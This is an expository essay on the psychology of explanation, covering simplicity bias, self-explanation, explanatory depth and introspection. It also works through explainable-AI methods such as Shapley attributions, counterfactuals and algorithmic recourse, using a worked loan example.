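Psychologists disagree about why people prefer simple explanations in cases like Treda's. Vrantsidis and Lombrozo, in *Inside Ockham’s Razor*, suggest that people overlook the causes that an explanation says are *absent*. An antique clock runs slow and skips hours. Misplaced spring-plugs would cause both problems, while worn gears would cause the first and a winding fault the second. Suppose each of the three faults is present in 80% of clocks, independently of the others. If we consider only the faults that each explanation says are present, the single fault is more probable:

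spring-plugs: 0.8

gears and winding: 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64.

But if the explanations also say that the clock has no other faults, the order reverses:

spring-plugs only: 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.032

gears and winding only: 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.128.

The pair is now four times as probable, because the faults are so common that few clocks have only one of them. If each fault were present in only 20% of clocks, the single fault would be more probable whether or not the calculation included absences.

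In three studies, 982 people compared explanations that explicitly ruled out the other faults. They tended to ignore these absences, which can lead people to prefer a single fault even when a pair of faults is more probable. The bias weakened when the effects could occur only if certain causes were absent, or when the researchers described the absences as causes with effects of their own.

Overlooking absences can't be the whole story, however. In Lombrozo's original experiment, the pair was already ten times as probable without counting any absences. If we read the choices as ruling out the other diseases, it was about 290 times as probable:

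one disease only: 0.067 × 0.187 × 0.173 ≈ 0.0022

two diseases only: 0.813 × 0.827 × 0.933 ≈ 0.63.

Someone who ignored absences but multiplied correctly would still have chosen the pair, yet 39% of the students did not.

Another possibility is that people prefer whatever is easier to think about. *Re-Evaluating the Role of Simplicity in Explanation Evaluations* reports that the bias towards simple explanations disappeared when researchers described the complex explanation more accessibly, without changing the number of causes, or when participants had seen several similar problems. When participants estimated how probable the explanations were before seeing the evidence, mathematical errors led them to favour the complex one. This is hard to reconcile with Lombrozo's view that people initially consider simple explanations more probable. But a preference for what is easier to think about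 fits Lombrozo's finding that most people chose two diseases once they knew how many aliens had both, since that number made the pair easier to assess.

Claudia Sehl, Stephanie Denison and Ori Friedman think the preference for simplicity extends beyond explanations. Neuroscience News' *Why We're Wired to Love Simple Solutions* describes their seven experiments, in which 2,820 people saw simple and complex methods of producing an outcome. Some judged the methods as explanations of why the outcome had happened, and others as ways to bring it about. Both groups preferred the simple methods when they had no statistics about how common or reliable the causes were. When they had statistics, the preference often shrank or reversed in both groups. The researchers conclude that people may judge explanations much as they judge ways of achieving a goal, and like both to be efficient.

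People might judge explanations and methods in similar ways because they care only about probability, rather than because they have a general liking for efficiency. A method that needs two things to go right is more likely to fail than one that needs only one, and an explanation that needs two things to have happened is often less probable.

*Simplicity is Used to Promote Accuracy (vs. Efficiency) in Explanation Evaluations* gives some support to the idea that people use simplicity to be accurate. In two studies with 766 people, those asked to be accurate relied on simplicity more than those asked to be efficient. People who used simplicity usually combined it with information about probability, and their judgements were slower but more accurate. This counts against the view that simplicity is mainly a shortcut. It doesn't show that simplicity made the judgements more accurate, though, since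 careful people may both take longer and consider more kinds of information.

Preferring simplicity can also be a sound strategy. *Paradoxical parsimony* (2024) used simulations to show that simpler explanations deserve more weight when a system has more hidden variables, and found that people's judgements followed this pattern. This result belongs with the Bayesian arguments for simplicity. However, it concerns how complicated a theory of a whole system should be, whereas Treda's doctor already knows which diseases exist and what they cause.

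These accounts make different predictions about the antique clock, so one set of experiments could test several of them. Researchers could keep each fault at 80%, rule out all other faults, and give the gears-and-winding combination a short, familiar name such as "general wear". If people prefer the single fault because it is easier to think about, the new name should remove the preference. If they prefer it because they overlook absences, the name should make little difference, but reminding them that the single-fault explanation requires the gears and winding to be sound should weaken the preference. Vrantsidis and Lombrozo's changes to the absences don't separate these possibilities cleanly, because giving an absence its own effect may also make the single-fault explanation harder to think about.

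Time pressure should strengthen a preference for what is easy, but weaken a preference that people rely on to be accurate. To test the idea about efficient methods, researchers could make the single fault more expensive to produce than the pair, without changing how often each occurs. If people judge explanations as they judge methods, the cost should affect which explanation they prefer, even though it is irrelevant to which is true.

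Accuracy is unlikely to be the only reason people prefer simpler explanations. In their 2022 paper, Vrantsidis and Lombrozo gave a second group of 233 people the probabilities they needed for Bayes' rule. Simplicity had less influence on how probable this group thought an explanation was than it had in the first group, but about the same influence on how satisfying they found it.

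## How explaining changes what people learn and believe

People often learn something by working out an explanation, even when nobody tells them whether it is right. Explaining can also make them more confident of things for which they have no new evidence.

### Self-explanation

In 1989 the psychologist Michelene Chi and colleagues asked eight college students to study three worked examples from a physics textbook and to say aloud what they understood. On later problems, the four better students averaged 82% and the other four 46%. The better students had produced about 15 explanations per example, compared with fewer than three for the others. Explaining may not have caused the higher scores, though, because good students may just explain more.

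In *Eliciting Self-Explanations Improves Understanding*, Chi, de Leeuw and colleagues (1994) prompted fourteen eighth-graders to explain to themselves each of the 101 sentences in a text about blood circulation, while ten others read the text twice. Scores rose by 32 percentage points among the explainers and by 22 among the others. On questions that required students to infer something the text didn't state, such as why the vein from the lungs has no valve, the explainers gained 22.6 points and the others 12.5.

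The comparison was uneven. Reading twice was supposed to take about as long as explaining, but the explainers studied for over two hours on average and the others for just over one. At 22 places, the experimenter also asked the explainers what a part of the system was for, which may have shown them what to think about.

Later experiments make it more likely that explaining itself helps. Clearing House Unterricht's *Self-explanation as a learning strategy* (2023) summarises an analysis by Kiran Bisra and colleagues that combined 69 comparisons, with nearly 6,000 participants in total according to the magazine The Psychologist. On average, learners who were prompted to explain scored 0.55 standard deviations higher than those who weren't, so about 71% of them did better than the average learner without prompts. For mathematics, at least, there is much less evidence that the benefit lasts or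 appears in ordinary classrooms.

About a quarter of the eighth-graders' explanations were wrong, but this didn't seem to keep them from learning. One boy first believed that blood flows from the lungs straight to the rest of the body. When he read that it returns to the heart first, he put this into his own words and corrected himself. Chi and colleagues suggest that stating a wrong idea makes it easier to notice when the next sentence contradicts it. If so, the benefit depends on having a reliable text that contradicts the error.

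People often learn less from being given an explanation than from explaining something themselves. Lombrozo reports that explanations in lessons frequently fail to help, and that students who tutor others often learn more than the students they tutor. Explanations work better when they fit what the learner already knows and when the learner can ask for more.

### Looking for a broad rule

According to unification theories, a good explanation shows that a case fits a broad pattern. Williams and Lombrozo (2010), in *The Role of Explanation in Discovery and Generalization*, therefore predicted that people who try to explain something would look for broad patterns. They showed participants eight alien robots, four called "glorps" and four called "drents". Most glorps had square bodies and most drents had round ones, but this rule failed for two robots. A rule about feet worked for all eight,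 since glorps had pointed feet and drents had flat ones. It was harder to spot because no two robots had feet of exactly the same shape.

In three experiments, some participants explained why robots belonged to their categories and others did something else. These are the numbers who reported the rule about feet:

| What the others did | Explainers | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Described the robots | 26 of 75 | 6 of 75 |
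| Thought aloud | 48 of 120 | 16 of 120 |
| Studied as they liked | 17 of 60 | 8 of 60 |

Closer attention to the feet can't account for the first result, because the people who described the robots mentioned feet more often than the explainers did. The describers tended to name particular shapes, such as triangles, while the explainers more often used general words such as "pointy". About as many describers as explainers found one of the two rules, but most of the describers settled for the one with exceptions. The describers remembered individual robots better than the explainers did, at least those that fitted the body rule.

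In the second experiment, each participant explained or thought aloud about only two robots. For half of the participants, these were the two that broke the body rule. Eight of 60 people found the foot rule after thinking aloud about the exceptions, the same number as after thinking aloud about ordinary cases. Among the explainers, 26 of 60 found it after explaining the exceptions and 22 of 60 after explaining ordinary cases.

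Explaining might help people think of the right rule, or help them recognise it once they have thought of it. *Explanation Supports Hypothesis Generation in Learning* describes an experiment that measured the two separately and found that explaining helped people think of the rule. This effect is closer to abduction in Peirce's sense, the forming of hypotheses, than to Harman's rule for accepting them.

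Children also generalise more when they explain. *Learning By Thinking* (Lombrozo, 2017) describes a study in which young children heard stories with a moral. Children usually take a very narrow lesson from such stories, such as that dogs should be nice to three-legged dogs. Some children explained events at certain points in the story, while others answered yes-or-no questions about the same events. Those who explained were much more likely to state the general moral, even though nobody had told them whether their explanations were good.

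The psychologist Cristine Legare has studied how children come to think of causes they can't see. In one set of experiments, children first learned which blocks made a machine light up. When a block later did something unexpected, they were more likely to try to explain it than when it behaved as before. In other studies, children explained illness by hidden causes such as germs, which they had not thought of when only predicting who would get ill. This may be partly because explaining is easier than predicting, since the child already knows the outcome.

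Legare and Lombrozo also showed children aged three to six a new toy that made a fan spin. Those who explained how it worked, whether or not anyone had asked them to, learned more about the mechanism than those who only watched, but didn't remember the toy's colours any better. Explaining thus seems to direct children towards causes, as we would expect if they share the view of explanation in premise 1.

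### Overlooking exceptions

Looking for a broad rule works poorly when there isn't one. In the first experiment in *The Hazards of Explanation* (Williams, Lombrozo and Rehder), 240 people learned to sort ten vehicles into two types. For half the people, one type always suited cold climates and the other always suited warm ones. For the rest, this pattern had two exceptions. Each vehicle also had its own colour, so anyone could get a perfect score by memorising which colours belonged to each type.

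When there were no exceptions, the explainers learned slightly faster than people who thought aloud, though the difference was not statistically significant. When there were two exceptions, 52% of the explainers never sorted all ten vehicles correctly within 15 rounds, compared with 25% of those who thought aloud. Explainers learned less about the colours in both versions, but they needed the colours only in the version with exceptions.

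The second experiment had 164 participants, who learned which of ten people often gave to charity. Some explained each person's behaviour as they went along, while others expected to explain it later. When age and personality predicted giving with some exceptions, those who explained as they went along made more mistakes, mainly about the exceptions, and were still making them in the fifth and final round. Williams and colleagues suggest that stereotypes and conspiracy theories may grow in a similar way, when people try to explain a few atypical cases or chance events.

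Explaining may also change how people remember the evidence. In the experiments about the alien Treda, people who preferred an improbable single disease overestimated how common it was. Lombrozo reports that this error was larger when they chose an explanation before recalling the frequencies than when they recalled them first.

### Explanation in place of evidence

An explanation can affect people even if they don't believe it. In a 1977 study by Lee Ross and colleagues, participants read a real patient's case history and explained why the patient might later have, for example, committed suicide or run for office. They then learned that the event was invented and that nobody knew what the patient had done. They still considered the event more likely than did people who had not explained it.

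Derek Koehler reviewed many such experiments in 1991. People who explain why a Democrat might win the next election give the Democrat a better chance, and those who explain why cautious people might make better firefighters become more convinced that they do. Koehler proposed that people have to treat a possibility as true for a while in order to explain it. This changes which facts they notice and how they interpret them, and some of the effect remains when they go back to asking whether the possibility is true.

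If Sam spends five minutes at the table working out how Nora could have forgotten dinner, Sam will probably think it more likely that she forgot. Bayes' rule would justify this only if Sam had remembered something relevant, such as a busy week at Nora's office. Even then, Sam would have looked for evidence on only one side. Koehler found that explaining the alternatives as well reduces the effect.

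A good story can influence a decision even when everyone has the same evidence. Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie (1988) gave 130 mock jurors the evidence from a murder trial. When the prosecution's evidence followed the order of events and the defence's came witness by witness, 78% voted to convict. When this was reversed, 31% did. The order made one side's story easier to build but had no bearing on which story was true.

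People also offer explanations when asked for evidence. Deanna Kuhn interviewed 160 people, from teenagers to people in their sixties, about questions such as why released prisoners return to crime. Someone might answer that prison leaves prisoners without skills for a job. When asked how they knew this, many people described in more detail how a lack of skills leads to crime. That makes the theory easier to understand, but it isn't a reason to believe it. One example of evidence would be a finding that prisoners who learn a trade reoffend less than similar prisoners who don't. On each topic, fewer than half gave what Kuhn counted as genuine evidence.

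Sarah Brem and Lance Rips (2000) doubted that Kuhn's participants were confused about the difference between explanation and evidence. In their own experiments, participants relied on explanations mostly when they had little evidence, and cited evidence more often when they could imagine having any information they wanted. Kuhn's participants had probably never seen figures on reoffending, so a plausible mechanism may have been the best they could offer. A plausible mechanism can also justify giving a hypothesis a higher prior probability.

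That defence doesn't apply to people who have the evidence in front of them. Williams and colleagues describe a 2009 study by Kuhn and Jared Katz in which some students practised explaining causal claims. Afterwards, these students were more likely than others to justify such claims with possible mechanisms and to ignore data about whether the cause and effect occurred together.

### The feeling of understanding

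Most people think they know how a zip works until they have to explain it. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named this the *illusion of explanatory depth* in 2002. In their first study, 16 graduate students at Yale rated on a seven-point scale how well they understood devices including a zip, a flush toilet and a cylinder lock. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of some of them and rated their understanding again. The ratings fell, and fell further after a question that required real knowledge of the device, such as how to pick the lock.

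In further studies, the ratings also fell for natural phenomena such as tides. They fell much less for facts such as the capitals of countries, and hardly at all for procedures or the plots of films. So the modesty people feel after any test doesn't fully explain the drop. Rozenblit and Keil suggest that people mistake being able to see a device's parts for knowing how they work together. The illusion was stronger for devices with more visible parts.

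Here explaining made people less sure of themselves, but in Koehler's experiments it made them more sure. The tasks differ in how easily people can fail at them. A person who has to give every step between pressing a toilet's handle and refilling its cistern soon finds a step they don't know, whereas almost anyone can think of some reason why a Democrat might win.

In 2013 Philip Fernbach and colleagues asked people either to explain step by step how a political policy would work or to list reasons for their opinion of it. Explaining the policy lowered people's ratings of their understanding and seemed to make their opinions more moderate, while listing reasons did not moderate their opinions. In 2021 Jarret Crawford and John Ruscio repeated the work with more than 1,000 people. Step-by-step explanation again lowered people's ratings of their understanding, but it had no effect on how extreme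 their opinions were.

Hearing an explanation gives people less chance to find the gaps. In 2008 Deena Weisberg and colleagues showed people good and bad explanations of findings in psychology. One finding was that people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that people have trouble setting aside their own knowledge. The bad one merely restated that people make more mistakes when judging what others know. Some versions of each also included the irrelevant information that brain scans showed activity in frontal lobe circuits involved in self-knowledge.

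The 81 participants without training in neuroscience could usually tell good explanations from bad. But adding irrelevant information about brain scans made the bad explanations considerably more satisfying to them, and made almost no difference to the good ones. The added information also influenced 22 students who had just taken a course in cognitive neuroscience. It did not make the bad explanations more satisfying to 48 experts, who rated the good ones lower when they included irrelevant neuroscience.

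The versions with neuroscience were also longer, and people tend to prefer longer explanations. Lombrozo reports that in later experiments that separated the two, length and the mention of the brain each made explanations more appealing. Details from a more basic science have a similar effect in other fields, and irrelevant mathematics makes a scientific summary seem better. But adding a picture of a brain to an article seems to make little difference. In 2013, Robert Michael and colleagues combined ten experiments with nearly 2,000 people and found almost no effect.

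Lombrozo suggests that people may be using a reasonable rule of thumb, since technical language is often a sign of expertise. Even so, people's satisfaction with an explanation is weak evidence that it is good, and weaker evidence that it is true. In Weisberg's study, the finding was real and, as far as participants knew, so was the brain activity. Their mistake was to think that the brain activity explained the finding. A designer who only asks users how satisfied they are with an explanation could make the same mistake on a larger scale.

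### Explaining one's own choices

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people are often wrong about the causes of their own behaviour. In one of their studies, 52 shoppers chose the best of four pairs of stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but 40% of shoppers chose the one on the far right and only 12% the one on the far left. They gave reasons such as the knit or the feel of the fabric. Nobody mentioned position, and nearly everyone denied that it could have mattered.

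Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their choices. When asked why they did something, people look for a plausible cause, much as they would when explaining someone else's behaviour. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this with students who judged a job applicant from her file. Some versions of the file mentioned, for example, that she was attractive or had spilled coffee at her interview. For most of the judgements, the students were wrong about which details had influenced them. Their answers closely matched the guesses of people who had not seen the file about how such details would affect someone.

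Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller objected in 1978 that these questions were unfair. The researchers could see the influence of a detail by comparing groups, but each participant had seen only one version. The same applies to the stockings. If position had no effect, each pair would get about 25% of the choices. The actual figures, from left to right, were 12%, 17%, 31% and 40%, so position need have changed the choice of only about one shopper in five:

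(31 − 25) + (40 − 25) = 21%.

So many of the shoppers who denied that position influenced them could have been right, although a real difference in the fabric cannot have decided their choice either.

Ben Newell and David Shanks (2014) go further. They suggest that shoppers examined the stockings from left to right and tended to prefer a pair if it seemed at least as good as the best so far. The causes would then form a chain:

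position → order of inspection → apparent quality → choice.

On this account, a shopper who says "these felt softer" is wrong about the stockings but may be right about the immediate cause of the choice. The shopper leaves out an earlier cause. Nisbett and Wilson's results would then show that people know only part of the causal history of their choices, a weaker conclusion than that they invent their reasons.

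People's reasons are harder to defend in an experiment that Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues published in 2005. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face was more attractive. In some trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed at most about a quarter of these switches. When they didn't notice, they usually gave reasons as readily as they did for their real choices, and some mentioned features, such as earrings, that only the rejected face had and that therefore can't have caused the choice.

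Claire Petitmengin and colleagues repeated this experiment in 2013, but for some choices an interviewer first helped participants recall in detail how they had made the decision. With this help, they detected 80% of the switches. The researchers conclude that people can access their decision processes if someone guides them. But participants could notice a switched photograph just by remembering which face they had chosen, even if they didn't know why they had chosen it.

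## The causes of an automated decision

When a bank's program refuses someone a loan, the refusal is an event, so by premise 1 an explanation of it should give information about what the refusal depended on. It depended directly on the figures in the application and the rule the program applied to them, and indirectly on the data from which engineers derived the rule.

People who ask about an automated decision may want to know which inputs led the program to make it, or what in the world makes the predicted outcome likely. A correct answer to the first question can be badly misleading if it is taken as an answer to the second. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, trained a simple program on health-survey records of 25,535 people to predict from age, income, blood pressure and waist measurement whether someone would die within five years. In this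 program, higher blood pressure lowers the predicted risk, so a man may get a low risk partly because his blood pressure is high. That doesn't mean high blood pressure is keeping him alive. The program may have picked up this pattern because serious illness often lowers blood pressure.

In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) distinguish a person's real properties from the numbers entered into a program. Changing the number for the man's blood pressure changes the prediction but has no effect on the man. Because a program's inputs cause its output, we can find out what the output depends on without a theory of what causes death.

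### Dividing the credit among the inputs

*Feature attribution* gives each input a score for its contribution to an output. Many methods use *Shapley values*, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide a team's winnings among its members.

Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, invent a loan program that is simple enough to work through by hand. It adds an applicant's salary to five times their bank balance and approves the loan if the total reaches $225,000. Suppose Nora applies with a salary of $75,000 and a balance of $25,000. Her total is

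75,000 + 5 × 25,000 = 200,000,

so the program refuses. The average applicant in their simulation has a salary of $100,000 and a balance of $30,000, which gives a total of 250,000. Nora is 50,000 below that. If we start from the average applicant and put in Nora's salary, the total falls by 25,000, and if we then put in her balance, it falls by another 25,000. Each input therefore has a score of −25,000. In more complicated programs, the size of each change depends on the order in which we put in the inputs, so Shapley values average over all the orders.

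The method has to fill in values for the inputs we haven't yet added, and researchers disagree about how. Janzing and colleagues give the example of a program that takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs the first. In the data, the inputs always match, and 0 and 1 are equally common, so the average output is 1/2. Suppose both inputs are now 1, which makes the output 1. *Observational* Shapley values use the known inputs to guess the missing ones. Learning either input, even the second, which the program ignores, raises the expected output from 1/2 to 1. Whichever input we add first therefore gets the whole increase, and averaging over the two orders gives each input a score of 1/4. *Interventional* Shapley values fill in the missing inputs without regard to the known ones, so the first input scores 1/2 and the second scores 0.

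Only the interventional scores describe this program correctly, because it never uses the second input. Janzing and colleagues therefore recommend them. They also point out that SHAP, a software package for computing Shapley values, was based in theory on observational scores, but the software approximated them with interventional ones.

Chen and colleagues think the choice between interventional and observational scores depends on the question. They trained a program on real loan records to predict who would default. For each applicant, they ranked the inputs by score and replaced up to ten of them, one at a time, with the average value. The predicted risk of default fell far more when they followed the interventional ranking. In another test, 40 of 1,000 genes determined a simulated response to a cancer drug, and the observational ranking found more of the 40. The program in this test tended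 to use only a few genes from each correlated group, and observational scores spread the credit across the rest of the group. But genes with no effect can also get credit this way, so the ranking is better used to choose genes for further experiments than as a list of causes.

Observational scores can even credit a feature that the program never receives. When Chen and colleagues added body mass index to the features scored for the health program, it got a substantial share of the credit because it is correlated with the program's real inputs. They suggest that this could help expose programs that use other inputs as a stand-in for a characteristic they aren't supposed to use.

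Both methods have drawbacks. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) points out that observational scores require an extra model of how the inputs are related, while interventional scores depend on how the program behaves on unrealistic combinations of inputs. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that Kjersti Aas and colleagues prefer observational scores for managing risk, because interventional ones can be implausibly large when inputs are highly correlated.

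*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes a third method, which includes the effects that inputs have on each other. In Karimi and colleagues' example, people save 30% of their salary, so a lower salary also means a lower balance. Setting the average applicant's salary to $75,000 therefore lowers their expected balance from $30,000 to $22,500. If we put in Nora's salary first, the total falls by 62,500, and her actual balance of $25,000 then raises it by 12,500. If we put in her balance first, each input lowers the total by 25,000 as before, because her balance doesn't affect her salary. The averages are

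salary: (−62,500 − 25,000) / 2 = −43,750

balance: (12,500 − 25,000) / 2 = −6,250.

The program hasn't changed, but Nora's salary now gets seven times as much of the blame as her balance. The interventional scores describe what the program does with the two figures, and the causal scores also account for how she came to have them.

Nora is most likely to ask why the program refused her rather than approving her. All of these scores use the wrong foil for that question, because they account for the 50,000 gap between her total and the average, whereas she needs only 25,000 more to be approved.

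Scientists sometimes use attribution to look for causes in nature. *Explainable AI* (Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo, 2026) describes researchers who used SHAP to find the most important structures in a turbulent flow. They then rewarded a second program for acting on those structures, and this produced a very effective way to control the flow. The attribution alone showed only what a network's prediction depended on. The successful control is better evidence about the flow because it came from intervening on the flow itself. Vinuesa and colleagues warn that explainability can be illusory and that researchers must check whether an explanation corresponds to real causal influence.

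### The nearest counterfactual

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, propose telling people what would have led to a different decision. In their example, a bank refuses a loan to someone who earns £30,000 and tells them they would have got it with an income of £45,000. They define a *counterfactual explanation* as a statement of what the output would have been if some inputs had specified new values and the rest had stayed the same. The best one usually changes the inputs as little as possible.

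To find such an explanation, a computer searches for an input x′ that is close to the real input x and gives the desired output y′. It does this by minimising

λ × (output for x′ − y′)² + distance between x and x′,

and it increases λ until the output is close enough to y′. The result depends heavily on how we measure distance. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their previous grades, entrance-test score and race. One student had a previous grade average of 2.7 and a test score of 18.3. When they used the plain squared distance and kept race fixed, the student needed a grade average of 8.4, which is impossible, to get an average prediction. When they adjusted for how much each input varies and favoured changing fewer inputs, the student needed only a test score of 34.9. The program was the same both times, so the measure of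 distance in effect does the causal selection.

For both black students in this example, the nearest counterfactual changed their test score and also changed their race to white. This shows that the prediction depended on race. But a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged doesn't show that race was irrelevant, because there may be other ways to change the decision. Nearby counterfactuals can also be useless to people. The same kind of search can find changes to a photograph that people can barely see but that change an image classifier's answer.

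Wachter and colleagues deliberately ignore how the inputs affect each other, because accurate causal models are hard to build and explain. They want people to be able to use counterfactuals to check for errors in the data. If the bank recorded Nora's balance incorrectly, correcting the record won't change her salary, so it is right to keep the other inputs the same. But they also want people to use counterfactuals to get a better decision in future, and then it matters what else will change.

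### Advice that takes causes into account

Researchers call the means of getting a better decision *algorithmic recourse*. The nearest counterfactuals for Nora are a balance of $30,000 with the same salary, or a salary of $100,000 with the same balance:

75,000 + 5 × 30,000 = 225,000

100,000 + 5 × 25,000 = 225,000.

But if Nora earned more, she would also save more. Each extra dollar of salary would add 30 cents to her balance, so her total would rise by 1 + 5 × 0.3 = 2.5 dollars. She needs another 25,000, so a rise of $10,000 is enough. Karimi and colleagues calculate this with three steps that the computer scientist Judea Pearl proposed for evaluating counterfactuals:

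1. *Abduction.* Use the facts about Nora to work out the background factors that the model doesn't explain. The model's equation is balance = 0.3 × salary + u. Her salary accounts for $22,500 of her balance, so u is $2,500.
2. *Action.* Set her salary to $85,000 and leave the other equations as they are.
3. *Prediction.* Work out everything that follows. Her balance becomes 0.3 × 85,000 + 2,500 = $28,000, and her total becomes 85,000 + 5 × 28,000 = 225,000, so the program approves the loan.

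If we skipped the first step and gave Nora the $25,500 balance of a typical person earning $85,000, her total would be only 212,500, and we would wrongly conclude that an $85,000 salary isn't enough.

In this step, as in Peirce's abduction, we reason from evidence to something that would account for it. But we don't have to think of a hypothesis or compare it with rivals, because the equation allows only one value of u. If several values were possible, we could use Bayes' rule to calculate how probable each one is.

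For Nora, ignoring causes only means aiming for a higher salary than she needs, but in other cases the advice can fail completely. Karimi and colleagues imagine farmers who learn that their rice would have yielded more at a higher altitude. If they move the paddy uphill, the temperature falls too, and the predicted yield may not change. Nora would have a similar problem if she could earn $100,000 only by moving to an expensive city, where her balance would fall to $20,000. Her total would then still be 200,000. Karimi and colleagues prove that a nearest counterfactual generally guarantees the result only if none of the other inputs depend on the ones the person changes. They suggest calling such explanations "contrastive" instead of "counterfactual".

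They also tried their method on German credit data. For one 32-year-old man, the nearest counterfactual meant waiting six years before getting the loan. Their method found that he could instead wait one year and borrow $800 less. Across 50 rejected applicants, advice that ignored causes required on average 39% more effort, by their measure, with one type of program and 65% more with another. However, they chose the causal graph themselves and fitted its equations to the data, so these reductions in effort depend on the graph being right.

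People rarely know the true causal model. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a proof that nobody can guarantee recourse without the full model. It also describes a method that needs only the causal graph to find advice that will work with high probability.

Even with perfect recourse, Nora learns only how to get the loan. If she borrowed $5,000 from her family, her balance would reach $30,000 and the program would approve her application, but she would probably find it harder to repay the bank. To give her good advice about repayment, we would need to know what causes people to default, and we can't learn that from the program's rule.

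### What the listener already knows

Halpern and Pearl (2008), in *Causes and Explanations*, define explanation in terms of structural causal models and what the listener already knows. In an example they take from Peter Gärdenfors, a Mr Johansson worked with asbestos for years and has lung cancer. A listener who knows about his job but not that asbestos causes cancer needs to hear about the causal connection, while one who knows only the connection needs to hear about his job.

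In their basic definition, the listener knows the causal model but not which of several situations is the actual one. A fact or set of facts C explains an event E to this listener if

1. E happens in every situation the listener considers possible;
2. in each of these situations where C is true, C is enough to count as a cause of E;
3. no smaller part of C meets the second condition;
4. C is true in some of these situations and false in others.

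Here, C is a cause of E if, roughly, E would not have happened without C when we set certain other factors to chosen values. Suppose two arsonists each drop a match in a forest, and either match alone would have burned it down. The forest would still have burned without the first arsonist's match. But if we suppose that the second arsonist didn't drop a match, the forest would have burned only if the first did, so the first arsonist counts as a cause.

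If both matches were needed, each arsonist is a cause of the fire, but neither alone explains it to someone who thinks lightning might have helped instead. That person has to hear about both. People are usually satisfied with less, and Halpern and Pearl allow for *partial* explanations. For example, "Victoria went to the Canary Islands" partly explains her tan, while the full explanation also includes the sunshine. If there is a 90% chance that it was sunny there, given that she went and is now tanned, the partial explanation has a "goodness" of 0.9.

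A more general version of the definition covers listeners who don't know the causal model, which matters for automated decisions. Nora already knows her salary and balance, so telling her what they are explains nothing. She may not know that the program gives her balance five times as much weight as her salary. A bank employee who knows the rule but hasn't seen her file needs to be told her salary and balance instead. But if Nora thinks her balance is $35,000, she most needs to know that the bank has recorded it as $25,000.

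The fourth condition means that a designer must know something about the user to decide what counts as an explanation. The definition doesn't require C to be true, only that the listener consider it possible. Halpern and Pearl point out that a requirement that C be true is easy to add, and anyone using the definition for real decisions should add it.

### "Abductive" explanations that guarantee the output

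Researchers in formal explainable AI, who try to prove facts about a program's behaviour, use "abductive explanation" in another sense. *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (Soria, Chihani and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard definition. Suppose a program outputs c for an input v. An abductive explanation is a set of v's features such that the program outputs c for *every* possible input with the same values for those features. Researchers usually look for a *minimal* set, meaning that removing any feature would lose this guarantee.

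For Nora, the minimal set is her salary and her balance. Neither alone is enough for the refusal, since she could have got the loan with the same salary and a larger balance, or with the same balance and a higher salary. If the application form also asked for her postcode and the program ignored it, the postcode would not be in the set.

Soria and colleagues use an invented example to show why the guarantee matters. A network compares a photograph of a penguin with five features it has learned. It finds a strong match for the beak of a royal penguin and a weaker match for the neck patch of an emperor penguin. After weighing all five features, it scores "royal penguin" at 115 and "emperor penguin" at 47. Networks of this type explain their answers by showing the strongest matches, so this one might show only the beak. But another photograph could match the beak equally well and the emperor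 penguin's features better, giving scores of 115 for royal and 137 for emperor. Since the beak match is compatible with either answer, it can't fully explain why the network classified the first photograph as a royal penguin.

Computing these guarantees is hard because a computer has to show that no input with the chosen features gives a different output. For images, the usual method also produces a set of pixels, which may mean little to a person. Soria and colleagues therefore look for guarantees in terms of the features the network has learned. They avoid the most demanding calculations by using bounds on how well an image can match each feature.

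This is very different from inference to the best explanation, because there are no rival hypotheses to choose between. The program and the input are known, and the output follows from them with certainty. It most resembles Hempel and Oppenheim's model, with the program in place of the laws of nature. Removing features until the deduction fails is much like Strevens's pruning. The flagpole problem doesn't arise, because the features are inputs and the deduction runs from causes to effect.

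An output can have several minimal sets, and the definition doesn't rank them. Suppose a program refuses loans to everyone under 18 and everyone who has recently been bankrupt. For a bankrupt 17-year-old, either age or bankruptcy alone guarantees a refusal. Neither explanation shows the applicant how to get a loan, because the other factor would still lead to a refusal. A counterfactual explanation would have to include changes to both.

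### Is explainable AI causality in disguise?

Karimi (2026), in *Position*, argues that explainable AI is "causality in disguise". Researchers have proposed many conflicting methods and often blame the lack of a correct answer to compare them with. Karimi replies that there is a correct answer, given by the true causal model of whatever system we are asking about. He sorts the field's questions into six:

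- What explains the distribution of the data?
- What underlying factors generate the data?
- How does the program turn inputs into outputs?
- How do its internal mechanisms work?
- Why did it make this decision?
- Why would the decision have been different with a different input?

He calls an answer "accurate and complete" if it is exactly what the true structural causal model M gives. He then states two theorems. The first, *sufficiency*, is that full access to M is enough to answer all six questions accurately and completely if M has no loops and no unmeasured common causes. The second, *necessity*, is that a model that differs from M in even one equation, or in the probabilities of its background factors, is not enough to answer all six accurately and completely.

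The sufficiency theorem follows almost directly from the definition, because M's answers necessarily match themselves. The necessity theorem depends almost entirely on a further assumption, that the six questions *separate* all the models under consideration, meaning that for any two different models, at least one question has a different answer. Any model that differs from M therefore yields a different answer from M to some question, and by definition that answer isn't accurate and complete.

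It is also doubtful. Suppose the true equation for Nora's savings is

balance = 0.3 × salary + u,

where u is as likely to be any amount above zero as the same amount below it. A rival model has −u instead of +u. In the rival model, Nora's u is −$2,500 instead of $2,500, but it still predicts that her balance would be $28,000 if she earned $85,000. The two models agree on every question about salaries, balances and loans, although one of their equations differs. Karimi can say that they give different answers to the question about underlying factors. But if that question asks for the exact equations, the theorem says little more than that a model with the wrong equations has the wrong equations.

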